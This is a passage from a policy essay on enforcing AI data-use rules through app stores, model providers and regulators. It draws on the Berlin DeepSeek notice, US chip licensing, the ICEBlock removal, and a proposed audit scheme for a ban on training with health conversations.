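On 6 May 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner asked DeepSeek to leave the German app stores, stop sending users' data to China, or meet the GDPR's conditions for doing so. DeepSeek did none of these, so on 27 June the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under Article 16 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law on how online platforms deal with such content. A platform must review such a report promptly but can decide to take no action.

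Both companies refused to block the app, according to the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection's annual report, *Jahresbericht 2025*. The commissioner planned to challenge the refusals through the stores' complaints procedures and then, if necessary, through an out-of-court dispute body.

To respond to the notice, the stores had to resolve a difficult legal question. The GDPR requires special safeguards for transfers of personal data to countries, such as China, whose protections the EU has not recognised as adequate. Christakis objects that people who type into DeepSeek give their data directly to a Chinese company, which is not a transfer under the EDPB's guidelines. But in the report, the commissioner also objects to a later step, in which DeepSeek passes the data to other Chinese companies that process it on its behalf. Christakis's argument does not obviously cover that step. An app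 reviewer can check for a consent screen but is not equipped to settle a dispute like this.

Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns*, which summarises another article by Christakis, proposes using a binding order under Article 9 of the DSA instead. The company could appeal against the order, and regulators would use it only as a last resort against uncooperative companies with no base in the EU. An order would take longer to prepare than a notice, but the notice had achieved nothing by the end of the year.

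### A licence requirement for computing power

A government can also place a legal duty on the supplier in advance. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the United States has since 19 November 2026 required licences for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Before then, Chinese AI developers could use such chips in overseas data centres without importing them.

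The rule makes data centres responsible for knowing who their customers are. Unlike Apple and Google in the Berlin case, a supplier that needs a licence is not free to decline. Its task is also easier than that of most enforcers of data-use terms, because the requirement depends on who uses the chips and how much computing power they get, not on what happens to a particular set of data. Customers can still hide behind other companies, as the fraudulent accounts in Anthropic's distillation cases show. The rule is too new for anyone to know how often that will happen.

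### ICEBlock and informal pressure

The main danger of working through gatekeepers is that a government can use them to avoid legal process. In October 2025, Apple removed the iPhone app ICEBlock without a court order. The app let people report sightings of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officers and alerted other users nearby. Attorney General Pam Bondi said the Justice Department had demanded the removal. The senators who later wrote to Apple about Grok blamed pressure from the Department of Homeland Security, which oversees ICE.

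The government argued that the app put officers in danger. Officials pointed to a shooting at an ICE office in Dallas the previous week and said the gunman had looked up apps that track ICE agents. Apple said it had acted on information from law enforcement about safety risks.

The app's developer, Joshua Aaron, denied that it encouraged violence and compared it to map apps that let drivers report speed traps. Critics saw the removal as censorship of lawful speech about what officers do in public. In December 2025 Aaron sued federal officials, arguing that they had violated the First Amendment by coercing Apple.

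American law lets officials try to persuade a company to suppress speech but not coerce it into doing so, as the Supreme Court reaffirmed in *NRA v. Vullo* in 2024. Outsiders can rarely tell persuasion from coercion. The Justice Department was suing Apple for alleged monopolisation when it demanded ICEBlock's removal, so even a polite request could have felt like a threat.

If the app endangered officers, the government could have presented its evidence to a judge and Aaron could have answered it. Because Apple removed the app under its own rules, the government never had to prove its case. Aaron also had no other app store for reaching American iPhone users. Berlin's regulator also used the stores to pressure a developer, but it published its legal reasoning and the stores felt free to refuse.

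European law does not guarantee a fair process either. Tech Policy Press' *In Russmedia Ruling, the GDPR Displaces Europe's Rules for Online Speech* explains that someone who wants a false post about them removed can use the DSA's well-defined procedure. If they complain under the GDPR instead, they can credibly argue that the platform should not notify the author or allow an appeal.

A government that wants a gatekeeper to remove an app should have to make the request in writing, cite the law it relies on, and give the developer a chance to respond. The gatekeeper should publish the request unless a court forbids it. In an emergency, the gatekeeper could suspend the app first, as long as a judge reviews the decision within days.

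### Enforcing a ban on training with health conversations

A division of labour is easiest to judge on a specific rule, such as one that bars anyone from training an AI model on a person's health conversations in an app unless that person has agreed to it. In this example, the app lets people describe their symptoms to a chatbot and sends their messages through the developer's server to a model provider's API.

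A regulator should write the definitions, after consulting the public, and the stores and model providers should copy them into their terms. This prevents a gatekeeper from defining "training" to exclude its own products. The definition of training should cover customising an existing model as well as building a new one, and using summaries of conversations as well as the originals.

"Health conversation" is harder to define, because a remark such as "I slept badly" may or may not be about health. The simplest solution is to count every conversation in an app offered for health purposes as a health conversation, so that reviewers don't have to read people's messages. Questions about a rash typed into a general-purpose chatbot would fall outside the stores' rule, but the GDPR, which gives health data special protection, would still apply to them.

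The store's reviewer would open an account, refuse consent to training and check that the chatbot still works. The app must ask for this consent separately from permission to send messages to the model. Otherwise people would have to agree to training to use the chatbot.

The store could go further by supplying the consent prompt itself. The phone would then attach the user's answer to each message with a digital signature, a code that a developer cannot forge. A missing answer would count as a refusal. The signature should not identify the user, or it could become a new way of tracking people.

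The model provider could check these signatures. Many providers let customers adapt a model by uploading training examples. When a health app uploads conversations, the provider's software could reject any that lack a signed "yes", a technical block like the one on the IDFA. The provider would also have to keep the app's conversations out of its own training data, as Anthropic already promises in its commercial terms.

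A developer could still remove the signatures, disguise the conversations as invented examples, or train a model on its own machines. The auditor's job is to find such breaches. Before an inspection, testers would open accounts in the app, opt out of having their data used for training, and enter made-up symptoms in distinctive wording. The auditor would then search the developer's training files for those phrases. This works better than testing the finished model, which may never reproduce the phrases even if it was trained on them.

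The auditor would also compare a random sample of the training conversations with the consent records. If a share *f* of the conversations lacks consent, a sample of *n* will include at least one of them with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. For a sample of 150, that probability is about 95% if 2% of the conversations lack consent, but only 14% if 0.1% do. Sampling therefore finds systematic misuse much more reliably than occasional errors, and it works only on files the auditor gets to see. Bills for computing power can help reveal training runs the developer has not disclosed.

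Developers should pay for the audits through a common fund, but the regulator should choose the auditor, so that no auditor depends on a developer for future work.

A developer that loses access should be able to appeal first to the gatekeeper and then to an outside body. In the EU, that could be one of the DSA's dispute bodies, but their decisions are not binding, so the developer must also be able to go to court. Users also need a way to complain, because a store may wrongly clear an app that earns it money. An independent monitor like the German trustee for ATT could check that the stores hold their own health apps to the same rule.

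The regulator would step in when a breach requires more than a fix to the app. Its powers should match the stage the case has reached:

1. If there is good evidence that a developer is training on conversations without consent, the regulator orders it to pause the training and not to release the model. This order has to come within days.
2. If an inspection confirms the breach, the regulator orders the developer to delete the conversations and either delete the model or retrain it without them. The Kakao Pay case and the FTC's order on "related work product" are precedents for reaching beyond the original data.
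3. If the developer acted deliberately, profited from the breach or misled the auditor, the regulator also fines it.

A store should not decide whether a developer must delete a model. Deletion can destroy years of work, and a developer facing that loss should have the protection of a formal procedure and a court.

### How the division compares

| | Gatekeepers alone | Regulators alone | Divided work |
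|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Days for a missing consent screen; hidden training may never come to light | Days for an emergency order, often years for a final decision | Days for a missing screen; hidden training comes to light at the next audit, if the developer gets one |
| Coverage | Every app in the store, but only what reviewers can see | Any company the law covers, but only a few cases at a time | A basic check of every app and close inspection of some |
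| Accuracy | Good for screens, poor for servers | Good after an inspection | Good where an auditor has seen the files |
| Accountability | Mainly the gatekeeper's own appeal process | Courts, with public reasons | An outside appeal for removals and courts for deletion and fines |

The division improves coverage most if the auditor chooses its cases well. Suppose there are 5,000 health apps and enough money for 100 audits a year. Choosing at random would cover 2% of the apps, and perhaps a similar share of the conversations. If the 100 largest apps handled 80% of the conversations, auditing those would cover far more people. But small developers would then know they would not be audited, so the auditor should reserve perhaps 20 of the 100 audits for apps chosen at random.

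When the work is shared, a store may approve an app carelessly because it expects the auditor to catch problems, while the regulator may assume that the store has already looked. Each body therefore needs its own published duties and deadlines. Small developers may find signatures, consent records and audits expensive, which would favour the large companies that can afford them. Nobody has tried this whole arrangement, so the table shows only what it should do. The closest evidence is the Korean case, in which a regulator got a foreign AI company to suspend downloads, inspected its service and let it return once it had changed. But that case involved a single prominent app, and this arrangement would also have to cover thousands of small ones.

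### Where nobody controls the channel

A developer removed from an app store can still offer the same chatbot through a website. An organisation can block a website on its own network, as the Pentagon did with DeepSeek in January 2025 after staff had used it for about two days. Blocking a site nationwide requires internet providers to act, which is a much more drastic measure and raises the same concerns about legal process as the ICEBlock case.

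Open-weight models remove the model provider as a gatekeeper too. The company that trains such a model publishes its weights, so anyone can download and run it. DeepSeek, for example, released its models under a licence that allows this. A health app developer could customise one on its own servers, and no provider could reject the training file or close the account.

Downloads of DeepSeek's models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, rose by 960% in the nine months after R1's release. Christakis and Raj conclude that the regulators had no discernible effect on DeepSeek's growth worldwide. But most of the restrictions concerned the chatbot that DeepSeek runs itself, so downloads are a poor measure of whether the restrictions worked. Christakis and Raj also cite Microsoft research showing that use of DeepSeek remained low in North America and Europe.

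Even a government can struggle to find out where such a model is used. According to The Express Tribune's *US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems* (2026), the US Department of Homeland Security published an order in October 2026 telling civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and other companies' services that use its models. Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, calls those other services a major tracking challenge. An agency can look for the DeepSeek app on its phones, but it may not know which model a supplier's software uses.

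Running a model locally can also protect privacy. Christakis points out that an organisation that runs DeepSeek's model on its own servers sends no prompts to China. A hospital might reasonably prefer this to sending patients' messages to any outside provider. The hospital gains control over the data, but enforcing the ban on training then depends entirely on its discipline and the regulator's power to inspect it.

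Restricting access to computing power would do little here. A licence requirement for advanced chips can affect companies that train the largest models, but customising an existing model on a few thousand conversations takes far less equipment.

Deletion orders are much less effective once a developer publishes a model. The Berlin commissioner's annual report warns that removing personal data learned in training may require deleting or retraining the whole model, and that after publication this applies to every copy. If the health app's developer releases its customised model for download, a regulator can make the developer delete its own copy but can't get all the others deleted. For an open-weight model, an order to pause the release therefore matters more than any later fine.
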